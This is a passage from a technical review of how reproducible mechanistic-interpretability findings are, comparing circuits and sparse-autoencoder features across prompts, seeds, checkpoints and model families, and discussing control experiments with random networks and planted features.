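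Comparing similar tasks removes much of the apparent conflict with the Pythia results. Sequence completion closely resembles the copying task, and all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Changing a word's frequency leaves the rule and the relevant positions unchanged, but moving the requested object or adding another person to an IOI sentence may require a different computation.

The search method is a less likely explanation, because when Makou and colleagues repeated their comparison with EAP-IG, circuits were at most 4.6 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on others. The choice of metric may matter more. Makou and colleagues measured accuracy, while Rai and colleagues measured faithfulness, or how much of the model's logit difference the circuit recovered. If a circuit reduces the correct answer's lead from 4 to 2, the answer is still correct, but faithfulness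 falls from 1 to 0.5, assuming a baseline of 0.

A faithful circuit can combine mechanisms from two tasks. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama with an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The resulting circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the edges of the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits. Averaging had merged two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the good faithfulness scores.

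Their alternative, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before averaging.

1. They calculate an importance score for every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, they mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total importance.
3. They compress these patterns and use a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. They find a separate circuit for each group and test it on held-out prompts from all groups.

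The method cleanly separated different tasks and mostly separated the versions in the seven pairs that failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly worked on different versions, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary in only two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which still need transfer tests.

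### Seven choices and a regulatory claim

Circuits can differ even if the prompts come from the same task and every analyst makes reasonable choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied IOI in GPT-2 small and varied seven parts of the analysis: the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted input, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt version and the seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

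Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04. Two random circuits of the median size (200 edges) would have an index of about 0.003.

Mahale illustrates why this matters with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement for such a document, classifying the behaviour as dependent mainly on early, middle or late layers and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

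Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses supports it. The study's most lenient threshold was 80 percent, but only 41 percent of analyses supported the most common statement. Using the same metric throughout lowered the rate of disagreement to 59.4 percent, while fixing the prompt version or the seed made almost no difference.

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, the statements about layers still disagreed for 27.1 percent of pairs, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits. The searches therefore find some real structure, but not enough for analysts using different settings to agree reliably on where it is.

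Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable, unlike those in Pythia. The evidence is that two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 percent of prompts, barely more than their accuracies alone would predict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance.

This disagreement does not show that GPT-2 has many different mechanisms for IOI. Accuracy rose from 51 percent for the smallest circuits to 95 percent for the largest. If the test is a choice between two names, 51 percent is close to chance, and circuits performing at chance will disagree whether or not the model has a single mechanism. Among the largest circuits, agreement was 92 percent, mostly because both circuits were usually right.

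The selection rule may be part of why small circuits performed poorly. About half of the circuits were selected for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit. A few edges can be essential to a behaviour without being able to produce it alone. A test of whether the circuits represent different mechanisms would have to compare only those that reproduce the model's behaviour well, and run them on each other's prompt versions.

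## Circuits and features across checkpoints and separately trained models

Most of the reruns described so far changed the analysis but kept the same trained model. Repeating an analysis on another model tests a broader claim, the universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks develop similar features and circuits. In a 2020 essay quoted in Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Olah and colleagues wrote that if the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those models stopped changing.

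Studies of universality compare three kinds of models, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What changes | What a difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | The amount of training | Change during training |
| Models with different training seeds | The starting weights and usually the data order | Chance in training |
| Models of different size, data or architecture | These properties and the random draws of training | All of these together |

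In each case, some of the difference may also come from the circuit search.

Whether two models share a circuit depends on what counts as the same circuit. Within a layer, the numbering of attention heads is as arbitrary as the order of an SAE's latents, because the layer adds up the heads' outputs. Finding a circuit in head 4 of one model and head 7 of the same layer in another is therefore consistent with both models having the same circuit. Trott suggests comparing components by their function, their depth in the model, when they emerge in training, how they connect to other components, and their position in weight space.

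### Checkpoints of one training run

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion training tokens. For each of four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

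Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover, which copies the correct name to the output, after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in layer 11 replaced the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. Task performance remained fairly steady.

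To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the final model performs IOI. It follows the same three steps as GPT-2 small, in which S-inhibition heads turn attention away from the repeated name before the name movers act. Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, the researchers then calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected kind of head}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could influence the step}} .$$

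After the circuit had formed, this ratio was generally above 50 percent in models with at least 160 million parameters, and above 70 percent for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. It did not change abruptly when individual heads swapped roles.

Tigges and colleagues identified the heads of each kind afresh at every checkpoint, so the ratio tracks a role that different heads may fill over time. The ratio is good evidence that the main steps persisted, but a value of 50 percent does not rule out changes elsewhere. They tested whether the algorithm was stable only on IOI.

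The sets of components in the circuits were less stable. Overlap between checkpoints was higher and fluctuated less in larger models, but the circuit for choosing gendered pronouns changed considerably even late in training. Some of this fluctuation may come from the circuit search, since the IOI circuits were based on only 70 prompts. Repeating the search on new prompts at a single checkpoint would show how much the circuits overlap when the model has not changed.

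*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied how a larger model, OLMo-7B, learned facts such as the capital of Canada. It traced which of the model's 1,024 attention heads contributed to each token and assigned each head a role. General heads contributed throughout the sentence. Answer-specific heads contributed to the answers to particular facts and did not qualify for any broader role. Between the first snapshot and the final model, the number of answer-specific heads rose from 11 to 99, and the total number of active heads rose from 113 to 423.

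The answer-specific heads changed the most, with a Jaccard index of 0.2 between the final model and the previous snapshot. Two sets of equal size with that index share a third of their heads. Two random sets of 99 heads would have an index of about 0.05.

The earlier snapshot is the last checkpoint that Hakimi and colleagues sampled before the final model. The model had seen 838 billion tokens by then and 2,731 billion by the end, so about 70 percent of training lies between the two. They describe the snapshot as the checkpoint just before the final model, which suggests rapid turnover at the end of training, but the result shows only that many heads changed roles over a long period.

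The way the roles are defined may also exaggerate the turnover. A head counts as general if its average contribution over the sentence exceeds 0.1. If that average rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the head leaves the answer-specific set even if its contribution to the answer is unchanged. General heads and MLP blocks were more stable, but Hakimi and colleagues point out that their method tends to classify large units such as MLP blocks as general.

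### Language models with different training seeds

PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025, is the largest public collection for studying training seeds in language models. It contains fifty training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, one is the original Pythia run and the other nine use new seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the data order. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was mostly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs.

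Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes from this collection to study previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. For head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1) ,$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the token before it. At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott recorded the highest score among the heads of each model.

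Previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size and seed. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

The timing is probably less uniform than the correlations suggest. Curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes, but any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. Pythia's early checkpoints are also far apart, at 256, 512 and 1,000 steps, so the timing of the change is known only to within about a factor of two. Trott measured what the heads attend to and did not test whether the heads affect the model's predictions.

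Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a 3-million-parameter model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. For each token in context, they estimated how small changes to each head's weights affect the model's prediction of that token, relative to its overall loss. This gave each token a profile of 16 values, one per head, which they projected into two dimensions so that tokens with similar profiles appeared close together. Token types such as word endings and repeated sequences appeared in similar places in the plots for all four seeds. Because the plots reduce 16 dimensions to two, they are better evidence of a similar overall organisation than of matching heads.

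*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of circuits across seeds. It studies IOI in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, which Stanford researchers trained with one recipe but different seeds. The experiment had four steps.

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that the two prompts have different answers.
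2. In each model, they selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects.
3. For every one of the $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ subsets of these heads, they copied the heads' outputs at the last token from one prompt to the other.
4. They counted a success if the model then preferred the answer of the prompt that supplied the outputs.

If $\mu_S$ is the success rate of a subset $S$ over 2,048 prompt pairs, the circuit size at threshold $\tau$ is

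$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\} ,$$

the number of heads in the smallest subset whose success rate exceeds $\tau$. The table shows the highest success rates and the smallest subset above 0.9. Head 8.4 means head 4 of layer 8.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest subset above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 |
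| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 |

All six models chose the right name on about 99 percent of prompts or more. The five seed models were also similar internally. He and colleagues tested all 10,296 pairs of heads in each, and exactly one pair per model scored above 0.9. That pair always consisted of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10.

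At a threshold of 0.95, seeds 49 and 343 need three heads and the others need two. This need not mean that their mechanisms differ, because the success rates of the best pairs range only from 0.905 to 0.975, and the threshold falls within that range. In one seed model, the circuit size at 0.95 changed from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97 percent. The success rates are therefore more informative than the circuit size alone.

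GPT-2 small differs more clearly, because its best pair succeeds less than half the time. Its three heads all belong to the S-inhibition group in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. But its training differed from the other five models' training in more than the seed, so the gap does not measure seed dependence.

These subsets are far smaller than the 26-head circuit from 2022 because the test only finds heads that can switch the answer at the last token when the rest of the model runs normally. The heads that detect the repeated name at earlier positions remain untested and could differ between seeds.

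### Small networks that learn arithmetic

Small networks trained on mathematical tasks provided early evidence about universality, because researchers could describe their algorithms almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. It places each number on a circle and adds the two by adding their angles. For one frequency $k$, the score for a candidate answer $c$ is proportional to

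$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right) ,$$

which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 times as much as the right one, so the network adds up several frequencies to widen the gap.

Networks trained with different seeds use different frequencies. No frequency suits the task better than another, because multiplying every number by a nonzero constant modulo 113 leaves the addition rule unchanged but replaces each frequency with another. The main network uses five of the 56 distinct frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five. The algorithm can therefore be the same in every run even though the features are arbitrary.

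*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) challenged the idea that the algorithm itself is always the same. Small changes to the settings or starting weights led some networks to a second method, in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average points in the direction halfway between them, but its length is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{113}(a-b)\right)\right| ,$$

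so it carries little information when the points are nearly opposite. Some networks used both methods in parallel. McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued that these solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether the networks share an algorithm thus depends partly on how much detail its description includes.

Work on other mathematical groups led to a similar dispute. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, such as the ways of reordering five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023) proposed that networks represent each element $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$ and score an answer $c$ by

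$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) .$$

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when $c$ is the correct product, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity. Chughtai and colleagues called the evidence for universality mixed. All the networks they studied used the same family of matrix representations, but which ones a network learned, and in what order, seemed arbitrary. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues later explained networks trained on the same kind of task in terms of subgroups and their shifted copies. If researchers can describe similar networks in different ways, a difference between two published algorithms may come from the analysis rather than from training.

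He and colleagues compared only circuit sizes in 30 small recurrent networks, without naming an algorithm. Each network had six hidden units and learned to tell whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached perfect accuracy, but at a threshold of 0.9, ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

### Models that differ in more than the seed

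Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes learned the tasks in similar ways. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. The main steps of IOI were also similar, although Pythia 160M's circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in larger models. But all the models had the same training data and basic design, so this consistency may not extend to other model families.

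Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu selected groups of attention heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the results for IOI in percentage points.

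| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group mattered most in each model. The largest effects also far exceeded those of ablating random groups of heads in the same layers. In OLMoE, for example, ablating five name movers caused an 18-point drop, while ablating five random heads caused a 0.5-point drop on average.

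The ranking depends on the score, however. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE did not lower accuracy, but it reduced the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads still contribute strongly to the model's preference for the right name. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads reduced it from 90 to 38 percent and shifted the average preference to the wrong name. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the importance of the name movers is apparent only when other heads are removed.

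Differences in method may also explain why Xu's results on Pythia appear to conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy-suppression heads were central to IOI in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues chose heads partly by their causal effect and measured the logit difference, while Xu chose name movers by attention alone and measured accuracy.

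Xu concludes that no two of the twelve pairs depend most on the same group of heads to a comparable degree. The results for variable binding, in which the model must recall which city goes with which name, do not fit this claim well. Previous-token heads mattered most for this task in both OLMo and OLMoE, where ablating them lowered performance by 32 and 38 points, respectively. They also ranked first for Greater-Than in OLMoE, but the drop was only 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for task-specific heads, and eight previous-token heads were ablated against five task-specific ones.

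Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name in only 57 percent of IOI prompts and concludes that it cannot do the task. In contrast, He and colleagues found a preference for the correct name in 99.6 percent of prompts, and the 2022 study also found a strong average preference. This discrepancy casts doubt on part of Xu's setup and needs an explanation, but it does not invalidate the other results, because Xu excluded GPT-2 from the main comparison.

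Even if every number is right, the differences cannot be attributed to training seeds. Pythia and OLMo differ in training data and design, while OLMo and OLMoE share similar data but differ in architecture. Xu had only one trained model of each kind and lists the lack of repeated seeds as a limitation. Interpreting a difference between designs requires knowing how much models of the same design vary across seeds. Much of the difference between OLMo and OLMoE could be due to chance if a second OLMo with a new seed relied mainly on name movers, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if ten OLMo models all relied on S-inhibition heads.

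Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on previous-token heads. These heads had the largest effect in OLMoE on three of the four tasks, but all three results come from a single trained model.

He and colleagues found similar variation in the number of heads within the Qwen2.5 family. At a threshold of 0.9, recalling a country's capital takes two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but three in both the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, so size alone does not predict the number. All three models answer almost perfectly. In the Pythia models, larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The two measures differ, since the Qwen2.5 number includes the heads needed to switch the answer, while the Pythia number includes all the components needed to keep 80 percent of the performance.

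### Features in separately trained models

Comparing features between models is harder because each model has its own activation space. The two spaces may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if they don't, their axes don't naturally correspond. The cosine between two decoder directions is therefore uninformative. Researchers instead run both models on the same text and match latents whose activations are correlated.

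Lan and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They matched latents by activation, compared how the decoder directions in each model relate to one another, and reported significant similarity between models. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture without attention, and found similar counterparts for most features.

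Feature matches between models need a baseline, because two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds already disagree. Suppose 40 percent of the latents from one model have a counterpart in another. If two SAEs trained on the first model share only 42 percent of their latents, as in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, switching models has removed almost no matches. If they share 75 percent, as in GPT-2, nearly half of the expected matches are missing. The 42 and 75 percent figures were measured with decoder cosines, so a comparison between models would need a new baseline measured with activation correlations.

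A full test would apply the same matching rule to three pairs of SAEs:

1. Two SAEs with different seeds, trained on the same model.
2. SAEs trained on two models that differ only in their training seed.
3. SAEs trained on the two models of interest.

The drop in overlap from the first pair to the second estimates the effect of the model's seed, and any further drop estimates the effect of size, data or architecture. Each overlap should be averaged over several SAE seeds. The comparison also needs a lower baseline from models with random weights, because a latent that fires on a single word can have a counterpart in almost any model given the same text.

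Comparing neurons instead of SAE features removes the effect of the SAE's seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. The models could still represent the same features if their neurons are arbitrary mixtures of those features.

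### What tends to recur

Broad descriptions of a mechanism recur more often than detailed ones.

| Property | Evidence that it recurs | Evidence that it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attention head | Previous-token heads in every Pythia seed tested; name movers in several model families | The kind that matters most for IOI differs between families |
| Time of emergence | Similar across Pythia seeds and sizes | Slightly earlier in larger models |
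| Algorithm in outline | The main IOI steps across Pythia checkpoints and sizes | Two methods for modular addition, unless a more abstract description unites them |
| Layer of a head | One head in layer 8 for IOI in all five seed models | Previous-token heads in layer 3 or 4 of Pythia 14M |
| Individual head | No fixed identity across seeds | Heads exchange roles within one training run |
| Number of heads | Two for IOI in all five seed models at a threshold of 0.9 | Two or three at 0.95; two or three for factual recall in Qwen2.5 |

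Some of this pattern follows from the level of detail, because two models are more likely to agree by chance on a three-step outline than on a set of 20 edges out of 32,491. Researchers also look for kinds of head they already know, so they may recognise a familiar outline and miss a new mechanism alongside it.

Individual connections are the least tested part of these circuits, since none of these language-model studies compares edges between models that differ only in their training seed. Such a comparison would have to match heads by function, because head numbers are arbitrary, and then test whether edges differ more between seeds than between repeated searches on one model. For now, a circuit found in one model is a good guide to which kinds of head to look for in another, but researchers have to establish the heads' locations, number and connections again.

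## What rerunning an analysis can confirm

When a circuit from one trained model fails to appear in another, the claim about the first model may still be correct. What a rerun can show depends on the claim being tested. Trott distinguishes idiographic claims, which describe a single case such as one trained model, from nomothetic claims, which describe a population such as all models trained with one recipe. The table matches more specific claims to the reruns that test them.

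| Claim | Rerun that tests it | What a failed rerun suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reported numbers follow from the code and data | Recomputation | An error or an undocumented setting |
| A feature does not depend on the SAE's starting weights | Re-analysis with new SAE seeds | Other dictionaries divide the same activations differently |
| A circuit does not depend on the prompts drawn | Re-analysis on new samples of prompts | Too few prompts, or prompts that the model handles in different ways |
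| A circuit does not depend on the method | Re-analysis with another search, score or ablation | The claim holds only for the stated method |
| Models trained with this recipe share a mechanism | Model replication with new training seeds | Chance in training affects the mechanism |
| Language models in general share a mechanism | Model replication in other model families | The mechanism depends on design, training data or chance |

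Recomputation is the most limited test, but it can settle some open questions. For example, EleutherAI's overlap figure for Pythia SAEs is 53 percent, and Paulo and Belrose's is 42 percent. Running the code behind both figures would show whether the SAEs or the counting methods differed.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows why a failed model replication need not refute the original finding. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different seeds. The training text was mostly simple stories, but some passages contained a code word that the model had to repeat later. All six models learned to do this, each with different attention heads. A researcher who checked the second model's heads with the same numbers as those found in the first would find nothing useful, but the description of the first model would still be true.

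A few successful replications also leave room for many exceptions. He and colleagues found that two heads were enough to switch the answer in all five of their GPT-2 models, which were trained with different seeds. If a share $q$ of all such models lacked a two-head circuit, the chance of finding no exceptions in five draws would be $(1-q)^5$, which is still about 5 percent when $q$ is 0.45. Five successes out of five therefore rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, only the possibility that more than 45 percent of models trained this way lack such a circuit.

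### When both runs share a bias

Agreement between two runs is good evidence only if a false finding would probably not have repeated. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks a finding has a 50 percent chance of being real, and a real finding repeats 90 percent of the time. If an artefact repeats with probability $r$, the probability that the finding is real after one successful rerun is

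$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times r} = \frac{0.9}{0.9+r} .$$

If artefacts repeat 10 percent of the time, one successful rerun raises the researcher's confidence that the finding is real from 0.5 to 0.9. If they repeat 60 percent of the time, it rises only to 0.6. When artefacts repeat as often as real findings, a successful rerun provides no information.

More reruns help only if they can fail independently. With $r = 0.6$, three independent successes would raise the confidence to 0.77. But suppose 60 percent of artefacts always repeat because of a flaw in the shared code or prompts, and the rest never repeat. If 90 percent of real findings always repeat and the others never do, the confidence is 0.6 after one success and stays at 0.6 however many reruns follow. In that case, a researcher learns more by changing the suspect part of the analysis than by drawing another seed.

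Different runs can miss the same features, just as they can make the same false discovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 known features in artificial 100-dimensional data. Each data point combined an average of about 20 features. Some features appeared in 6 percent of data points and others in only three per million. Four types of SAE, with the correct number of latents and average sparsity, each explained about 71 percent of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 percent.

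Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare seeds in this test, but if two SAEs each miss most rare features, both will usually lack any given one. An inspector who found no rare deception feature in one SAE would therefore gain little reassurance from finding none in a second.

Similar repeatability does not guarantee similar accuracy either. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were almost equally repeatable on GPT-2. But when Korznikov and colleagues made all the planted features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8.

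The tests used to judge an SAE can be another shared source of error. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. They froze the decoder directions in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, they kept each decoder direction within 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8). In the summary results, these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

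If a researcher trained two SAEs with different fixed random decoders, both could score well even though their decoder directions would have almost nothing in common. Getting similar scores again would confirm that the result is repeatable, but not that either SAE had learned the model's features. Training the directions did improve reconstruction, by more than the explained variance figures of 0.79 and 0.85 might suggest. The partly random SAEs left 21 percent of the variance unexplained, which is 40 percent more than the 15 percent left when the directions were trained.

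### When disagreement is misleading

A rerun can reproduce a finding at one level of detail but not at another. Unstable latents in GPT-2 rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. Two circuits with no latents in common can produce nearly the same steering vector, and circuits with different edges can predict the same behaviour.

A rerun has to test the property the researcher claimed. If the claim is that one particular latent is the model's own unit for politeness, a second SAE without that latent counts against the claim. If the claim is that adding a certain direction makes the model's text more polite, the relevant test is to steer the model again on new prompts, whether or not another SAE contains the direction.

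The measure of agreement can also exaggerate a difference. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index treats every edge as equally important, and suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery. If $s_e$ and $s'_e$ are an edge's shares of the total importance in two circuits, one such measure is

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(s_e, s'_e)}{\sum_e \max(s_e, s'_e)} .$$

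Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an ordinary index of 0.54. Suppose the 14 shared edges have the same weights in both circuits and account for 95 percent of the importance in each. The weighted index is then $0.95/1.05$, or 0.90. The six unshared edges in each circuit hardly matter here, but a single index value is not enough to tell whether that is true of any real pair.

Disagreement also does not prove that a question has no unique answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that some of the instability they measured could come from small samples or approximation error, which researchers may be able to reduce.

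Resampling prompts cannot show that an explanation is unique either. As the number of prompts grows, the average scores stabilize, and a fixed search rule will usually return the same circuit each time. But a different rule might return another circuit that fits equally well. To test for uniqueness, researchers have to search deliberately for such alternatives, as they did when they listed every circuit in the small XOR network.

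### Controls that a rerun lacks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four problems with interpretability findings. Results may vary between runs, even the best available explanation may fit the model poorly, several explanations may fit equally well, and the measurement may not test the claim. Rerunning an analysis mainly reveals variation between runs, so the other problems require different tests.

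The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5 percent false positive rate, a thousand tests of pure noise produce about 50 positive results. The equivalent control for interpretability is to run the full analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism being studied.

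In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored explanations of 100 latents from each SAE by how well a language model could use each explanation to recognise the words that activated the latent. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, although the gap was wider in the smallest models.

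To check that the test could fail, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word. The explanation scores then fell close to chance. A random network that keeps the same vector for each word still responds consistently to that word, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on one word and is easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represented more abstract features. In random models, the spread was generally lower and did not increase in this way. Explanation scores did not reflect this difference because a simple latent can score as high as an abstract one.

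Low repeatability across SAE seeds did distinguish the random GPT-2 from the trained one in the control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, even though explanation scores could still be high. Repeatability may have been low because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 latents, so each run could have selected or grouped the tokens differently. The control used TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs are more repeatable than TopK SAEs on the trained GPT-2 and might be on a random one too, so each type of SAE needs its own control.

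Besides random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other controls, such as randomising a single block, shuffling the labels, using a partly trained checkpoint or rotating the activation space at random. These controls test different claims. For example, rotation changes what each neuron represents but preserves all distances and angles, so it is a good control for claims about individual neurons. It is a poor control for SAE features because an SAE retrained on the rotated activations should find rotated versions of much the same directions.

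If the real network scores higher than all $B$ random versions, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, the smallest the comparison can give, so 20 random versions are enough to get below 0.05. Running them takes little compute when the analysis only reads activations, but an SAE analysis requires training a new SAE on each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so training 20 would take about ten days.

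For circuits, Xu compares the selected heads with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. In one of the six small models, removing four heads from the first layer reduced accuracy on the code-word task from about 96 to 20 percent. Removing four other heads from that layer had no effect, so the damage depended on which four were removed. Xu also recommends removing every head in the layer to find the largest effect its heads could have.

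### Planted mechanisms and fresh inputs

Running a method on random networks shows how often it reports structure that isn't there. Researchers can also plant a known mechanism in a network and check whether the method finds it. For example, the transfer tests on small transformers separated two rules that the researchers had trained into them. Success on a planted example matters most when the example is as difficult as the real problem.

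Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests with artificial data typically planted about two features per dimension. They planted 32 per dimension, because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. The tests by Wang, Quach and colleagues and by Marks and colleagues were easy by this standard, with at most two features per dimension. The results of these two sets of tests show that the methods can work, but not that they would work with more features per dimension.

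Researchers also need to test a finding on inputs they didn't use to select it. They often try many candidate circuits on one set of prompts and report the best. Some candidates score well by luck, and rerunning the analysis on the same prompts will reproduce those scores exactly.

He and colleagues measured this problem in their six GPT-2 models. For each model, they tested the claim that some small set of heads could switch the answer at a rate above a threshold, which they set half a percentage point above the best set's true rate so that the claim was false. When they tested every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any set passed, they wrongly accepted it 38 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted it 16 percent of the time.

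### What a finite experiment can certify

He and colleagues also developed a theory of how many interventions a claim about a mechanism requires. They define a certificate as a stopping rule that lets a researcher assert a claim while keeping the chance of a false assertion below a chosen level $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism is. The researcher can stop once the evidence is sufficient, without fixing the number of trials in advance.

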